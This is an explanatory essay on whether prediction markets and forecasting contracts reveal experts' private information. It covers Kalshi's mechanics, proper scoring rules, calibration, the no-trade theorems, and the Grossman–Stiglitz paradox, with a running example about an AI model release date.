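# Do prediction markets reveal what experts know? The no-trade argument, forecasting contracts and questions about AI

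## What do prediction markets and forecasting contracts pay for?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payout depends on whether a stated event happens. The standard contract, called an event contract, pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. These contracts cover elections, inflation figures, the weather and company announcements. People who never trade also watch the prices, because a price can serve as a forecast.

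The University of Iowa opened an early market of this kind in 1988. It had fewer than 200 traders, and its forecast came within 0.2 percentage points of that year's presidential popular vote, according to *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders* (CLS Blue Sky Blog). US regulation then kept such markets small for decades. In November 2020 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, licensed the exchange Kalshi to run event contracts without limits on stakes. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) gives this history and the first systematic evidence on Kalshi's prices. By June 2026 the CFTC was proposing new rules for event contracts (*Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations*, 2026).

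Under a forecasting contract, a buyer agrees to pay a forecaster according to how accurate her forecast proves. Like a prediction market, this rewards people for being right about the future, but the money comes from the buyer rather than from opposing traders on an exchange.

### One trade

A contract might pay out if an AI company releases its next model to the public by 31 December. Most of its traders follow the company from outside, though a few may work there. The contract has to define in advance what counts as a release, including whether a preview for selected customers does, and exactly when the deadline passes. Works in Progress' *Why prediction markets aren’t popular* (2024) gives "Will GPT-5 be released by 2025?" as an example of the questions that advocates would like to see traded, but that wording leaves unclear whether the deadline is the start or the end of 2025.

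Kalshi's *Working with Event Contracts* explains that the exchange pairs a buyer of YES with a buyer of NO, who together put up exactly $1. If one pays $0.60 for YES, the other pays $0.40 for NO. Whoever is right receives the whole dollar.

| | Company releases the model in time | Company does not |
|---|---|---|
| YES buyer (paid $0.60) | gains $0.40 | loses $0.60 |
| NO buyer (paid $0.40) | loses $0.40 | gains $0.60 |

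Both pay up front, so neither can lose more than the stake or fail to pay the other.

Suppose the YES buyer gives the release a probability of q. She expects to gain q × 0.40 − (1 − q) × 0.60 dollars, which simplifies to q − 0.60. She therefore expects a profit if she thinks the release is more than 60% likely, and the NO buyer expects one if he thinks it is less than 60% likely. When many people think 60% is too low, they buy YES and the price rises until enough others are willing to buy NO. That is why people read a price of 60 cents as a probability of 60%.

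A market price is only a loose guide to traders' average belief. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2004) works out what a price reveals if all traders stake their whole budgets on whichever side they think is underpriced, and if budgets are unrelated to beliefs. When YES trades at 60 cents, 60% of the money must be on YES and 40% on NO, because only that split buys equal numbers of the two contracts. So 60% of traders think the release is more than 60% likely, but the price reveals very little about how far any trader's belief is from 60%. Their average belief could be anywhere between 36% and 84%.

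In reply, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, pointed out that people rarely bet everything they have. They modelled traders with logarithmic utility, a standard way to describe people who grow more cautious as a bet takes up more of their wealth. Such a trader buys or sells in proportion to the gap between her belief and the price, so purchases and sales balance only when the price equals the average belief (weighted by wealth, if richer traders hold different views). When they modelled other attitudes to risk, with beliefs spread over about ten percentage points, the price usually stayed within a percentage point of the average. The gap was wider at prices near $0 and $1 and when beliefs were more dispersed. Manski's case is extreme, and for most purposes it seems fair to treat the price as a rough average of what traders believe, though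 it is harder to tell whether the price also reflects what they know.

### The order book, and where the money comes from

An exchange usually shows two prices for the same contract. Its order book lists the orders waiting for someone to accept them. In an example from Kalshi's *The Orderbook*, the best bid for YES is $0.71 and the lowest offer is $0.74. The same orders appear on the NO side as a bid of $0.26 and an offer of $0.29, since selling YES at $0.74 amounts to buying NO at $0.26. The three-cent gap is called the spread, and anyone who wants to trade immediately pays it.

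Traders do not always place enough orders on their own, so exchanges look for market makers, people or programs that always quote prices at which they will buy and sell. A market maker who buys YES at 71 cents from one customer and sells it at 74 to another earns three cents whatever the AI company does. Kalshi recruits firms for this job, and its *Initial Market Maker Program Terms and Conditions* require participants to quote prices in designated contracts during specified hours, with the aim of narrowing the spread.

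Market makers also risk losing money to traders who know more than they do. Bartlett and O'Hara found in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (2026) that market makers on Kalshi typically hold a position until the contract settles. If a market maker sells YES at 74 cents to an employee who knows that the release is going ahead, and keeps the position, she loses 26 cents. She needs almost nine ordinary round trips at three cents each to earn that back.

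Before fees, Kalshi's participants "simply swap money", as Bürgi and colleagues put it, so trade among them is zero-sum. Fees make it negative-sum. Until April 2025, Kalshi charged whoever accepted an offer 0.07 × P × (1 − P) dollars per contract, where P is the price. At 60 cents the fee was about 1.7 cents, so a buyer who accepted an offer at that price had to think the release almost 62% likely in order to expect to break even. Kalshi has since begun to charge people who post offers as well.

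Shares differ from event contracts, as Works in Progress points out. A company uses its shareholders' money to make things that people pay for, and most diversified shareholders can come out ahead over the years. An event contract doesn't finance anything, and its only useful product is its price, which anyone can read for free.

### Paying by score

A forecasting contract needs a payment formula, and an obvious formula can reward exaggeration. Suppose the buyer fines the forecaster the absolute difference between her forecast and the outcome, counting a release as 1 and no release as 0. If she thinks a release is 70% likely and reports 70%, she expects a fine of 0.42. If she reports 100% instead, she expects a fine of only 0.30.

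Squaring the distance cures this. The squared penalty, also known as the Brier score, is one of the standard losses that *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) lists for yes/no events. A forecaster who believes 70% and reports 70% faces a penalty of 0.3² = 0.09 if the company releases the model and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't, so she expects

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

If she reports 90% to sound more confident, she expects

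0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening minimizes her expected penalty by reporting 70%. For a belief p and a report r, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (r − p)². She can reduce the first term only by learning more. The second term is the added penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when she reports what she believes.

A formula with this property is a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define it as a rule under which a forecaster maximises her expected score by reporting her true probabilities. The rule is strictly proper if every other report gives her a lower expected score. Many rules qualify. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and its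 rival Metaculus uses a logarithmic score.

To turn the penalty into a contract, a buyer might offer $1,000 minus $1,000 times the penalty. The honest forecaster then expects $790 and the exaggerator $750, so the contract rewards honesty, assuming that the forecaster cares only about her expected pay and that nobody else is paying her to shade her answer. Manski suggested a similar alternative to markets, in which informed people are asked directly for their probabilities and rewarded by a proper scoring rule. A buyer can ask people who would never open a trading account, and can see how much they disagree, which a single market price doesn't show.

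### Calibration

The usual test of a set of forecasts is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Events priced at 70% should happen 70% of the time. Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts, so one release or one missed deadline can't show that a price of 60 cents was wrong.

Bürgi and colleagues ran the test on more than 300,000 Kalshi prices from 2021 to April 2025. Prices tracked outcomes fairly well overall, and their errors shrank as closing time approached. But cheap contracts won less often than their prices implied and expensive ones slightly more often, a pattern called the favourite–longshot bias. On a cheap contract, even a small pricing error can cause a large percentage loss. For example, a 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time loses 40% of the stake on average. In the Kalshi data, buyers of contracts under 10 cents lost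 more than 60% of their money.

A good calibration record alone is weak evidence that experts' private information has reached the price. If AI companies met 60% of their announced deadlines, a market that always priced contracts on those deadlines at 60 cents would be perfectly calibrated, even if no trader knew anything about a particular company. The companies' staff could do far better, with prices near $1 for models about to ship and near zero for those in trouble. Their forecasts would have what Gneiting and Raftery call sharpness, which is the concentration of a forecast on particular outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery note that forecasts drawn from long-run weather records are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness. The squared penalty does reflect differences in sharpness, averaging 0.24 for the market stuck at 60 cents and almost nothing for the staff.

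### Acquiring, revealing, combining

Discussions of prediction markets often fail to distinguish three tasks: getting someone to acquire information, getting her to reveal it, and combining it with what others know. A payment can accomplish one of these without accomplishing another.

Acquiring information takes time and money. An outside analyst could spend a week studying the AI company's job adverts and computing contracts, but she will do so only if the reward covers the week. Under the $1,000 contract, a forecaster who starts at 70% and could learn the answer for certain would raise her expected pay from $790 to $1,000, so finding out is worth up to $210 to her. In a market, her reward depends on how much she can buy before the price reaches her estimate. Works in Progress describes a contract that trades at 50 cents when the right price is 60, where $100 of purchases would close the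 gap and all her work would earn a few dollars. Siemroth argues that traders with more money to stake have stronger reasons to inform themselves and also move prices further, so a few rich traders can push a price in the right direction.

An engineer at the company has no such costs, because she learns the release schedule in the course of her job. But she lacks a reason to disclose it, and she may have strong reasons to keep quiet. A proper scoring rule pays her to disclose it, because she expects to earn more the closer her report is to what she believes. A market pays her for trading, and disclosure is a by-product. She earns the most if nobody works out what she knows until she has finished buying.

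People easily mistake combining information for averaging forecasts. Suppose everyone starts with a 50% forecast of release, and two employees each learn something different that would raise it to 80%. One learns that training went well, and the other that marketing has booked a launch venue. Their average forecast is 80%. But each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of release by four, so someone who had both, and had reason to treat them as independent, would put the odds at 16 to 1, or about 94%. Economists use the term information aggregation when a price converges to the forecast that all the traders' pooled information would support. Wolfers and Zitzewitz showed that a price is roughly an average of beliefs, which can be far from that forecast. Goel, Reeves and Pennock likewise treat truthful reporting and accounting for who is better informed as separate features of a mechanism.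 Under a contract with a single forecaster, the buyer has to combine that forecast with any other information.

### The puzzle

Advocates hope that a market will do all of this through one price. The law scholars Todd Haugh, John Holden and Matthew Turk make the usual argument on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that people who bet on their predictions have an incentive to find and reveal information, and that the resulting forecast benefits everyone, including those who never trade.

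The engineer knows that the release has slipped to February, while YES still trades at 60 cents. She buys 1,000 NO contracts for $400 and collects $1,000 after the deadline. Her $600 profit is the money that the traders on the other side paid for YES. Those traders never agreed to pay for her information, while people who want to know the release date can get the answer from the market price for free. Under a forecasting contract, a buyer who wanted the answer would have knowingly paid her for it.

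Other traders have reason to refuse the bet, because they know that some traders may work at the company. A careful person who sees YES offered at 60 cents has to wonder what the seller knows. The no-trade theorem shows that, under certain conditions, rational people who trade only for profit will not trade at all. *Five Open Questions About Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) concludes that most prediction markets have trouble attracting enough *uninformed* traders. *Prediction Markets “Fail” To Mooch*, a post by the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias, describes such traders as people who subsidise a market for free, for reasons of their own, and adds that a sponsor could pay the subsidy instead. Without uninformed traders or a sponsor, the engineer finds nobody to trade with, and the price never reflects what the engineer knows about February.

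## Why would rational people refuse to bet against someone who may know more?

The no-trade theorem grew out of an earlier result about disagreement. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that two people who start from the same probabilities cannot keep disagreeing once their opinions are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. This holds even if they have quite different evidence.

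### Aumann's agreement theorem

Suppose Ann and Bob have a coin of unknown bias, and both initially consider every bias equally likely. Each tosses it once in private. Ann gets heads, so she puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. Bob gets tails, so he puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

The exchange takes longer if neither knows how many practice tosses the other made. Ann's 2/3 could come from one head in one toss, or from three heads in four tosses. But she and Bob can keep revising and announcing their numbers, and Aumann's theorem implies that this continues until the numbers are equal.

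To state the theorem, we need three definitions:

- An information partition sorts the possible states of the world into groups. A person learns which group contains the true state, but can't tell the states within that group apart.
- People have a common prior if they assign the same probabilities to the states before learning anything. Any later difference of opinion then comes from a difference in information.
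- A fact is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. If Ann and Bob watch something happen and see each other watching, it becomes common knowledge.

The theorem is that if two people have a common prior and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal.

Two people can know each other's probability for an event and still disagree. In Aumann's example there are four equally likely states, a, b, c and d, and the event happens in a and d. Ann learns whether the state is in {a, b} or {c, d}. Bob learns whether it is in {a, b, c} or is d. Suppose the true state is a. Ann gives the event a probability of 1/2 and Bob gives it 1/3. Ann knows Bob's number because he would have the same information in a and b. Bob knows Ann's number because she would say 1/2 in every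 state. The theorem allows them to disagree because Bob doesn't know that Ann knows his number. He can't rule out state c, where Ann would think d possible, and in d he would be certain of the event.

Ann and Bob would reach the same probability if they told each other their estimates. If Bob announces 1/3, Ann can rule out d. If the state were c, she would then be certain that the event won't happen. When she repeats 1/2 instead, Bob can rule out c, and he moves to 1/2 as well.

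The proof is short. If a fact is common knowledge, it holds throughout some set of states that contains the true one. Each of Ann's groups lies wholly inside or wholly outside this set, and so does each of Bob's. Ann's probability for the event is common knowledge, so it is the same in all her groups inside the set and equals the event's probability given the whole set. The same is true of Bob's probability. Since they have a common prior, the event has only one probability given that set, so their probabilities must be equal.

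### From disagreement to trade

Two people who bet against each other at 60 cents seem to disagree openly about the chance of a release. But people also trade to reduce their risks, and some dislike risk more than others, so a theorem about trade has to deal with more than opinions. Milgrom and Stokey (1982) proved one. In their model, a state of the world combines an outcome, which affects what people's possessions are worth, with signals, which matter only as evidence about the outcome. Their Theorem 1 has four conditions:

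- Every trader is at least weakly risk-averse, so nobody prefers a gamble to receiving its average payout for certain.
- The traders' starting positions are Pareto-optimal. Before any private information arrives, no trade with payments that depend only on the outcome could make one trader better off without making another worse off.
- The traders have concordant beliefs. They agree on how likely each signal would be under each outcome, even if they disagree about the chance of the outcome itself.
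- Once private information has arrived, it is common knowledge that a proposed trade is feasible and that every trader likes it at least as much as not trading. The payments in this trade, too, depend only on the outcome.

Under these conditions, every trader is indifferent between the proposed trade and no trade. If all of them are strictly risk-averse, they don't trade at all.

Concordant beliefs are a weaker requirement than a common prior. Two traders might initially put the chance of a release at 40% and 70%, yet agree that a leaked launch video is nine times as likely if a release is coming as if it isn't. Under the second condition, they have already made whatever bets their initial disagreement justified.

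The proof is by contradiction. If the theorem were false, some trade would meet the conditions and at least one trader, say Ann, would strictly prefer it to not trading.

1. Because everyone's approval is common knowledge, there is a set of states in which everyone approves and which nobody's information cuts across. Each trader therefore always knows whether the true state is in this set.
2. Now go back to the time before anyone had private information, and imagine a contract to carry out the trade if the state turns out to be in the set and to do nothing otherwise. Each trader would like this contract at least as much as no contract, because it has a non-negative value to him for every piece of information he might receive. Ann would strictly prefer it.
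3. This contract depends partly on the signals, so it contains side bets on them. Replace the payments under each outcome with their average. Since the traders have concordant beliefs, they all compute the same averages, and payments still match receipts. Since they are risk-averse, none of them minds losing the side bets.
4. The traders now have a contract that depends only on the outcome, harms nobody and benefits Ann. They could have signed it at the start. But the starting positions were Pareto-optimal, so no such contract can exist.

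Strictly risk-averse traders can't even be indifferent to a real trade. If they were, they would all have preferred a half-sized version of it to no trade at all at the start, which is impossible for the same reason.

Milgrom and Stokey explain that if traders' starting positions leave no reason to insure, a trader can only be hoping for an advantageous bet. The others' willingness to take the opposite side is then evidence, for at least one trader, that his own side is bad. The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after Marx's joke that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

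### Five signals and one bet

Milgrom and Stokey give an example in which the bet looks good to both sides. Ann and Bob have a common prior over two outcomes, Yes and No, and five signals. Neither learns exactly which signal has occurred, except at the ends of the list.

| Signal | Probability with Yes | Probability with No | Ann learns | Bob learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
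| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

The proposed bet is for one dollar at even odds. Bob pays Ann if the outcome is Yes, and Ann pays Bob if it is No. Suppose signal 3 occurs. Ann learns that the signal is 3 or 4, so her probability for Yes is (0.05 + 0.15)/0.30, or 2/3. Bob learns that it is 2 or 3, so his probability for No is (0.15 + 0.05)/0.30, also 2/3. If they pooled their information, they would know that the signal was 3 and that the two outcomes were equally likely.

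A naive bettor considers only her own information. If Ann and Bob are both naive, each expects to win 2/3 of the time and gain 33 cents on average, so they bet.

A slightly more sophisticated Ann considers what she can learn from Bob's acceptance. If the signal is 3, Bob gives No a probability of 2/3 and accepts. If it is 4, he knows only that it is 4 or 5, gives No a probability of 5/9 and also accepts. Since he would accept in either case, Ann learns nothing new from his acceptance. Bob reasons the same way about Ann, who would give Yes a probability of 5/9 at signal 2 and 2/3 at signal 3, and would accept at both. He learns nothing new either, so they still bet.

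Fully rational bettors also consider how the other person would reason, and can start with the ends of the list. At signal 1, Bob knows the signal and gives No a probability of only 1/5, so he refuses. Ann refuses at signal 5 for the same reason. Now suppose Ann learns "1 or 2". If Bob accepts, the signal must be 2, because he would have refused at 1. Ann has only a 1/4 chance of winning at 2, so she should refuse. Bob should likewise refuse when he learns "4 or 5", because if Ann accepts, the signal must be 4, where his chance is also 1/4.

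These refusals remove any expected gain from betting at signal 3. Ann has learned that the signal is 3 or 4, but she realises that Bob would refuse at 4, so he would agree to bet only at 3. Bob has learned that it is 2 or 3 and realises that Ann would refuse at 2, so he too can expect a bet only at 3. Each then has an even chance of winning or losing a dollar. They may still bet if they are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average payout, but they will refuse if they are even slightly risk-averse.

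At signal 3, each knows that the bet looks attractive to the other at face value. But as far as Ann knows, the signal may be 4. If it were, Bob would think it might be 5, where Ann would turn the bet down. So Ann doesn't know that Bob knows that she finds the bet attractive. Common knowledge fails at this step, and a bettor who stops reasoning before reaching it will take the bet. A longer list of overlapping signals can make the chain of refusals as long as one likes, so no fixed number of reasoning steps can prevent every such bet.

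People can reach the same conclusion by talking. *Don't Bet on It* (Geanakoplos and Sebenius, 1982) models two people who discuss whether a proposed bet is acceptable. It shows that if they have a common prior and each knows what kinds of information the other could have, the discussion reveals enough to make the bet unacceptable. In the five-signal example, suppose Ann and Bob both say they like the bet, which rules out signals 5 and 1. They think again, and both say they still like it. That rules out 2, where Ann would have changed her mind, and 4, where Bob would have. Both now know that the signal is 3, and the apparent advantage is gone.

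### Bets between strangers

Traders on an exchange don't discuss their bets with each other, but the same problem arises. *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations* (Tirole, 1982) gives the example of a seminar speaker who states a proposition and considers betting that it is true. A listener who knows nothing about the subject won't bet against someone who has worked on it, but one who has thought of a counterexample will. The speaker can expect takers only when he is probably wrong, so he doesn't offer the bet. An outsider who posts an offer on the AI release is in the speaker's position, and the engineer who knows about the delay is like the listener with the counterexample.

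Tirole proved a version of the no-trade result for a purely speculative market, in which the traders' gains sum to zero and nobody's existing wealth depends on the outcome. The traders share a common prior, and each infers what he can from the price. A trader takes part only if he expects a gain of at least zero, given his signal and the price. His expected gain is therefore still at least zero when averaged over all the signals he might have received at that price. Since the gains of all traders sum to zero, each of these averages must be exactly zero, so no trader can expect a profit whatever his signal. Risk-averse traders therefore stay out, while risk-neutral traders may take part but don't expect to gain.

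Event contracts fit this description closely, except that fees make the total negative, so under Tirole's assumptions even risk-neutral traders would stay away.

Neeman (1996), in *Common Beliefs and the Existence of Speculative Trade*, showed that the same problem arises in an anonymous order book if everyone is certain to act rationally. Posting an order doesn't make a trade common knowledge, as a handshake does, because the trader doesn't know whether anyone will accept it. But if there is any chance that the trade will go through, a rational trader considers in advance the circumstances in which someone would accept her order. With a common prior and no unmet need for insurance, neither side can strictly prefer trading to not trading.

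The theorem depends on the traders' rationality being common knowledge, and Neeman found that it can fail if they have even slight doubts. Suppose the signal is again 3, and Ann thinks there is a 1% chance that Bob would mistakenly accept at signal 4. The bet is then worth taking for her, because she breaks even on average if the signal is 3 and has a 3/4 chance of winning if it is 4. Bob can hope for a similar mistake by Ann at signal 2. Each expects to gain about one cent, and neither has made a mistake. Neeman proved more generally that traders who aren't too risk-averse can bet arbitrarily large amounts even when they are almost sure of one another's rationality, and even when each knows the others are rational, knows that they know this, and so on for any finite number of levels.

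But not every error in reasoning leads people to bet. Geanakoplos (2021), in *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, worked out which errors in handling information make speculation possible, and found that a person who always ignores unpleasant news isn't necessarily "a sucker for a bet". It seems reasonable to conclude that people should usually be suspicious of anyone willing to bet against them, but that a total absence of trade depends on assumptions that no real market meets exactly.

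### When somebody knows the answer

The engineer knows that the release won't happen in time, which is stronger than having better evidence than other traders. In *No Trade Under Verifiable Information*, Galanis (2025) investigated when such knowledge rules out trade even between people with different priors, a case Aumann's theorem doesn't cover.

In the simplest case, everyone knows that one trader always knows what the contract will pay. Nobody can then openly disagree with her about its value, whatever their priors, so nobody will take the other side. Galanis objects to letting an employee with such knowledge trade because rational people would see the danger and leave, and without trade the price might fail to reflect what she knows. The usual objection is that she would take other people's money.

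Galanis shows that much less knowledge can have the same effect. For example, an expert might be unable to measure the oil in a well but certain to recognise a dry one. For a yes/no contract, it is enough that one trader would be sure of the outcome in at least one state that the traders' common knowledge doesn't exclude. Her probability for the event would be 0 or 1 in that state and something else in another, so it can't be common knowledge. His main theorem covers contracts with many possible values. It requires only a trader who would know in one state that the value is above some threshold, and in another that it is below. He also proves that this condition is necessary, meaning that without it some set of priors would lead to trade. However, that half of the proof assumes a contract that pays a different amount in every state, and an event contract has only two possible payouts.

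Galanis's result covers only trades in which the traders' exact estimates are common knowledge. Suppose Ann would buy YES at 50 cents whether she was certain of a release or thought it 60% likely. Bob, whose prior is more pessimistic, could sell to her knowing that she wanted to buy but not how sure she was. This loophole doesn't exist when a trader always knows the answer, because her wish to buy would reveal it.

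Traders can also bet against each other when their combined information would settle the question. In an example from Galanis, recast here as an event contract, YES pays out if two clues match. Ann sees one clue and Bob sees the other, so they could find out by comparing clues. Ann's prior probability of a match is 1/3 and Bob's is 2/3. Seeing a single clue changes neither probability, and both are common knowledge. Bob is still happy to buy YES at 50 cents, and Ann is happy to sell it to him.

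Talking can even lead to a bet that someone's knowledge had prevented. Galanis adds a state to the example in which the contract would pay much more and Ann would know it. At first, because this state is possible, Ann and Bob can't have common knowledge that both are willing to trade. Then Ann announces an ordinary estimate, Bob concludes that the extra state hasn't occurred, and their original disagreement returns.

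### What the theorem leaves possible

Ann and Bob would have wanted to make their bet before they saw any clues, so it isn't a counterexample to Milgrom and Stokey. They disagree about how often the clues match, but they agree about how often each clue appears when there is a match and when there isn't, so their beliefs are concordant. If they were risk-averse and had already bet as much as they wanted, they would have had no reason to bet again after seeing the clues.

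People who read evidence differently do have a reason to trade when news arrives. Suppose Ann and Bob both put the chance of a release at 60%, and the AI company then cancels a public event. Ann thinks a cancellation is twice as likely if a release is coming, because staff would be busy preparing it, so she raises her estimate to 75%. Bob thinks it is twice as likely if no release is coming, because the project may be in trouble, so he lowers his to about 43%. They can now bet against each other at 60 cents, even though each knows the other's opinion, because neither is persuaded by it. Milgrom and Stokey show that if traders start from a Pareto-optimal position, public news leads to no further trade if and only if they agree on how much more likely the news is under one outcome than under another.

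Scholars have long disputed whether rational people can differ in this way. Aumann cites the game theorist John Harsanyi, who argued that people who had always received the same information would have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann acknowledges that people who respect each other's opinions still "disagree heartily", which might count against Harsanyi. But he doesn't think this settles the matter, because each person may suspect the other of systematic errors in judging evidence.

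The theorem also doesn't rule out hedging. The owner of a start-up that would lose its customers after the release might buy YES at 65 cents even though she thinks the release is only 60% likely, because the contract would pay her when she most needed the money. The seller expects a profit and the owner gets insurance. The theorem doesn't apply because the trade makes both better off, which means their starting positions weren't Pareto-optimal.

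According to Tirole, speculation can return when some traders are hedging, start with different priors, enjoy risk, are irrational, or buy and sell regardless of price. If none of these conditions holds, a trader can't expect to profit from private information. Milgrom and Stokey proved that prices can still come to reflect that information, but they acknowledged the disturbing question of why traders would bother to gather it.

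## Can a price carry information if nobody profits from trading on it?

A price can carry information even if nobody trades. Milgrom and Stokey proved that rational traders won't bet on private information alone, then considered a market that opens twice, once before anyone has private information and once after. They found that the second price can reflect everything the traders collectively know, even though no contract changes hands.

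### A price that moves without trade

Suppose YES closes the first round at 50 cents, and two employees then learn that training went well and that marketing has booked a launch venue. As before, their combined evidence is 16 times as likely with a release as without one.

Milgrom and Stokey's Theorem 2 gives a new price that fully reveals this evidence. For each outcome θ, the old price is multiplied by the probability of all the traders' signals under that outcome:

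new price(θ) = old price(θ) × P(all signals | θ)

Only the ratio between the prices matters. The ratio of YES to NO started at 1 to 1 and is now 16 to 1. The pair costs $1, so YES is at about 94 cents. Someone who had both pieces of evidence would also put the probability of YES at about 94%.

Nobody wants to trade at 94 cents, because all the traders had already bet as much as they wanted at 50 cents and they agree on how strong the new evidence is. For example, a trader who originally thought a release only 40% likely bought NO in the first round and stopped when another contract was no longer worth the extra risk. The new evidence multiplies her odds of a release by 16, which raises her estimate to about 91%. The odds implied by the price are also multiplied by 16, so she still wants the position she already holds.

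A newcomer who sees YES at 94 cents can't tell how much of that price comes from evidence and how much from the traders' original opinions or their need for insurance. Someone who watched the price go from 50 to 94 can attribute the rise to evidence, because in this model only information changes between the two rounds. Milgrom and Stokey therefore argue that traders learn from the change in a price rather than its level.

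Theorem 3 concerns how this affects a trader's own information. In the five-signal example, suppose YES starts at 50 cents. The fully revealing prices for signals 1 to 5 are then 80, 25, 50, 75 and 20 cents. When signal 3 occurs, Ann knows only that it is 3 or 4, and from that alone she would put the chance of Yes at 2/3. But the price stays at 50 cents, so she can infer that the signal is 3 and the chance is 1/2. She would reach the same answer from the price alone. Milgrom and Stokey say that the price change "swamps" the private signal.

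They prove that this happens even when the price reveals less than everything. Ann is content with the same holdings in both rounds, so an extra dollar under each outcome is as useful to her as before. If the odds implied by the price have tripled and she still doesn't want to trade, her own odds must have tripled too. Anyone who knew her original opinion could work out her new one from the price change, without knowing her signal. (The proof assumes that traders are strictly risk-averse, with smooth preferences, and that they start from a Pareto-optimal position.)

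A price can swamp every trader's signal and still contain none of the information they hold jointly. Suppose the question is whether two clues match, and Ann sees one clue while Bob sees the other. If both start at 50%, the price can stay at 50 cents even though they could settle the question together. Theorem 2 shows that a fully revealing price exists, but Milgrom and Stokey acknowledge that less revealing prices may also exist.

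### What would move the price?

Theorem 2 describes a price at which nobody wants to trade, but not how a market would get there. Public news can move the price there without a single trade. If the AI company announces a delay, everyone who has posted an offer cancels it and posts a new one, and the price can fall from 60 cents to 5.

Private information can't reach the price this way, because the people who quote prices don't know what the engineer knows. She could offer to sell YES at 5 cents, but that would reveal her information and earn her nothing. If she expects the price to reflect her information already, she has no reason to act on it, and unless she acts, the price can't reflect it.

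Milgrom and Stokey ask in their conclusion how prices come to reflect information if informed traders don't trade or ignore their own signals. They write that a satisfactory answer requires a model of how prices form, and that the no-trade theorem applies to every such model in which traders have rational expectations, meaning that they draw all the correct inferences from prices and know that others do the same.

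Milgrom (1981), in *Rational Expectations, Information Acquisition, and Competitive Bidding*, had already objected that most models of this kind don't model how prices form, and that simple procedures for reaching their equilibria can be open to severe manipulation. He offered a model of bidding instead, in which people's information can affect the price through the bids they make.

Trades can also convey information. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis 2026) describes a trader who thinks the price is too high and sells, which pushes it down. The others try to infer what he knows, combine it with what they know, and trade. This continues until the price reflects all their information. In Galanis's experiment, an automated market maker accepted every order, so the traders never had to find a willing partner. Three AI agents received private signals that together settled a yes/no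 question. In the two easier versions, the median market's probability for the correct answer was almost 1. It was 0.73 in a harder version and 0.50 in the hardest, which required more than two steps of reasoning about what others knew. Newer models did better in April 2026 on every version except the hardest. So even when every order is accepted, the price can fail to combine traders' information if they can't work out what earlier trades meant.

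### Why research might not pay

Suppose YES trades at 50 cents and an analyst could spend $5,000 researching the AI company's plans. She expects the research to leave her either 80% or 20% confident of a release, with equal chances. If she ends at 80%, each YES contract bought at 50 cents has an expected profit of 30 cents, so she needs to buy about 16,667 of them to recover the $5,000. If she ends at 20%, she needs to buy the same number of NO contracts.

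But other traders may guess why she is buying. If her first order moves the price to 80 cents, she has no profitable trades left and loses almost all of the $5,000. Economists had argued that a person with private information could speculate without moving prices much because she was small compared with the market. Milgrom and Stokey reply that under rational expectations a trader with new information is never small, because any attempt to use it puts it into the price.

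*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) turns this difficulty into a paradox. In its model, traders can pay to learn something about the return on a risky asset, or infer what they can from its price for free. Suppose the price reveals everything the informed traders know. Each of them could then stop paying and do just as well by watching the price, so none of them pays. But if nobody pays, the price reveals nothing, and someone can gain by paying for the information, provided it isn't too expensive. Once he does, the price reveals what he learned, and he again has no reason to pay. No number of informed traders is stable, so the market has no equilibrium.

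The model does have an equilibrium if something besides information moves the price. Grossman and Stiglitz let the supply of the asset vary at random, so an uninformed trader can't tell whether a high price reflects good news or a shortage. Liquidity traders, who buy and sell for reasons other than information, can have the same effect on an exchange. Informed traders then profit until enough others have joined them that the advantage just covers the cost of research. If some traders pay and others don't, the part of the information that stays out of the price is

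1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

Here ρ² is the squared correlation between the price and what research would reveal, so it equals 1 when the price reveals everything that research would. The cost of research is c, and a measures the traders' aversion to risk. The quality of the research is n, the variation in returns it explains divided by the variation it can't. If n is 1 and a × c is 0.1, ρ² is about 0.78. If c halves, ρ² rises to about 0.89.

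The amount of random variation doesn't appear in the formula. More of it obscures the information in the price, but it also makes research more profitable, so more traders pay for research. In this model the two effects cancel exactly. As the variation shrinks, fewer traders become informed and trade falls towards zero. Grossman and Stiglitz point out that if running the market costs anything, it will close for lack of trade before the random variation disappears.

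They also consider adding a security that pays 1 if the asset's return is above average and 0 otherwise, which is an event contract. Uninformed traders could then use two prices to work out two unknowns, the informed traders' information and the random supply. Under weak assumptions, the prices would reveal both, and the paradox would return. So a new prediction market can weaken the incentive to do research even if it reveals more of what people have already found out.

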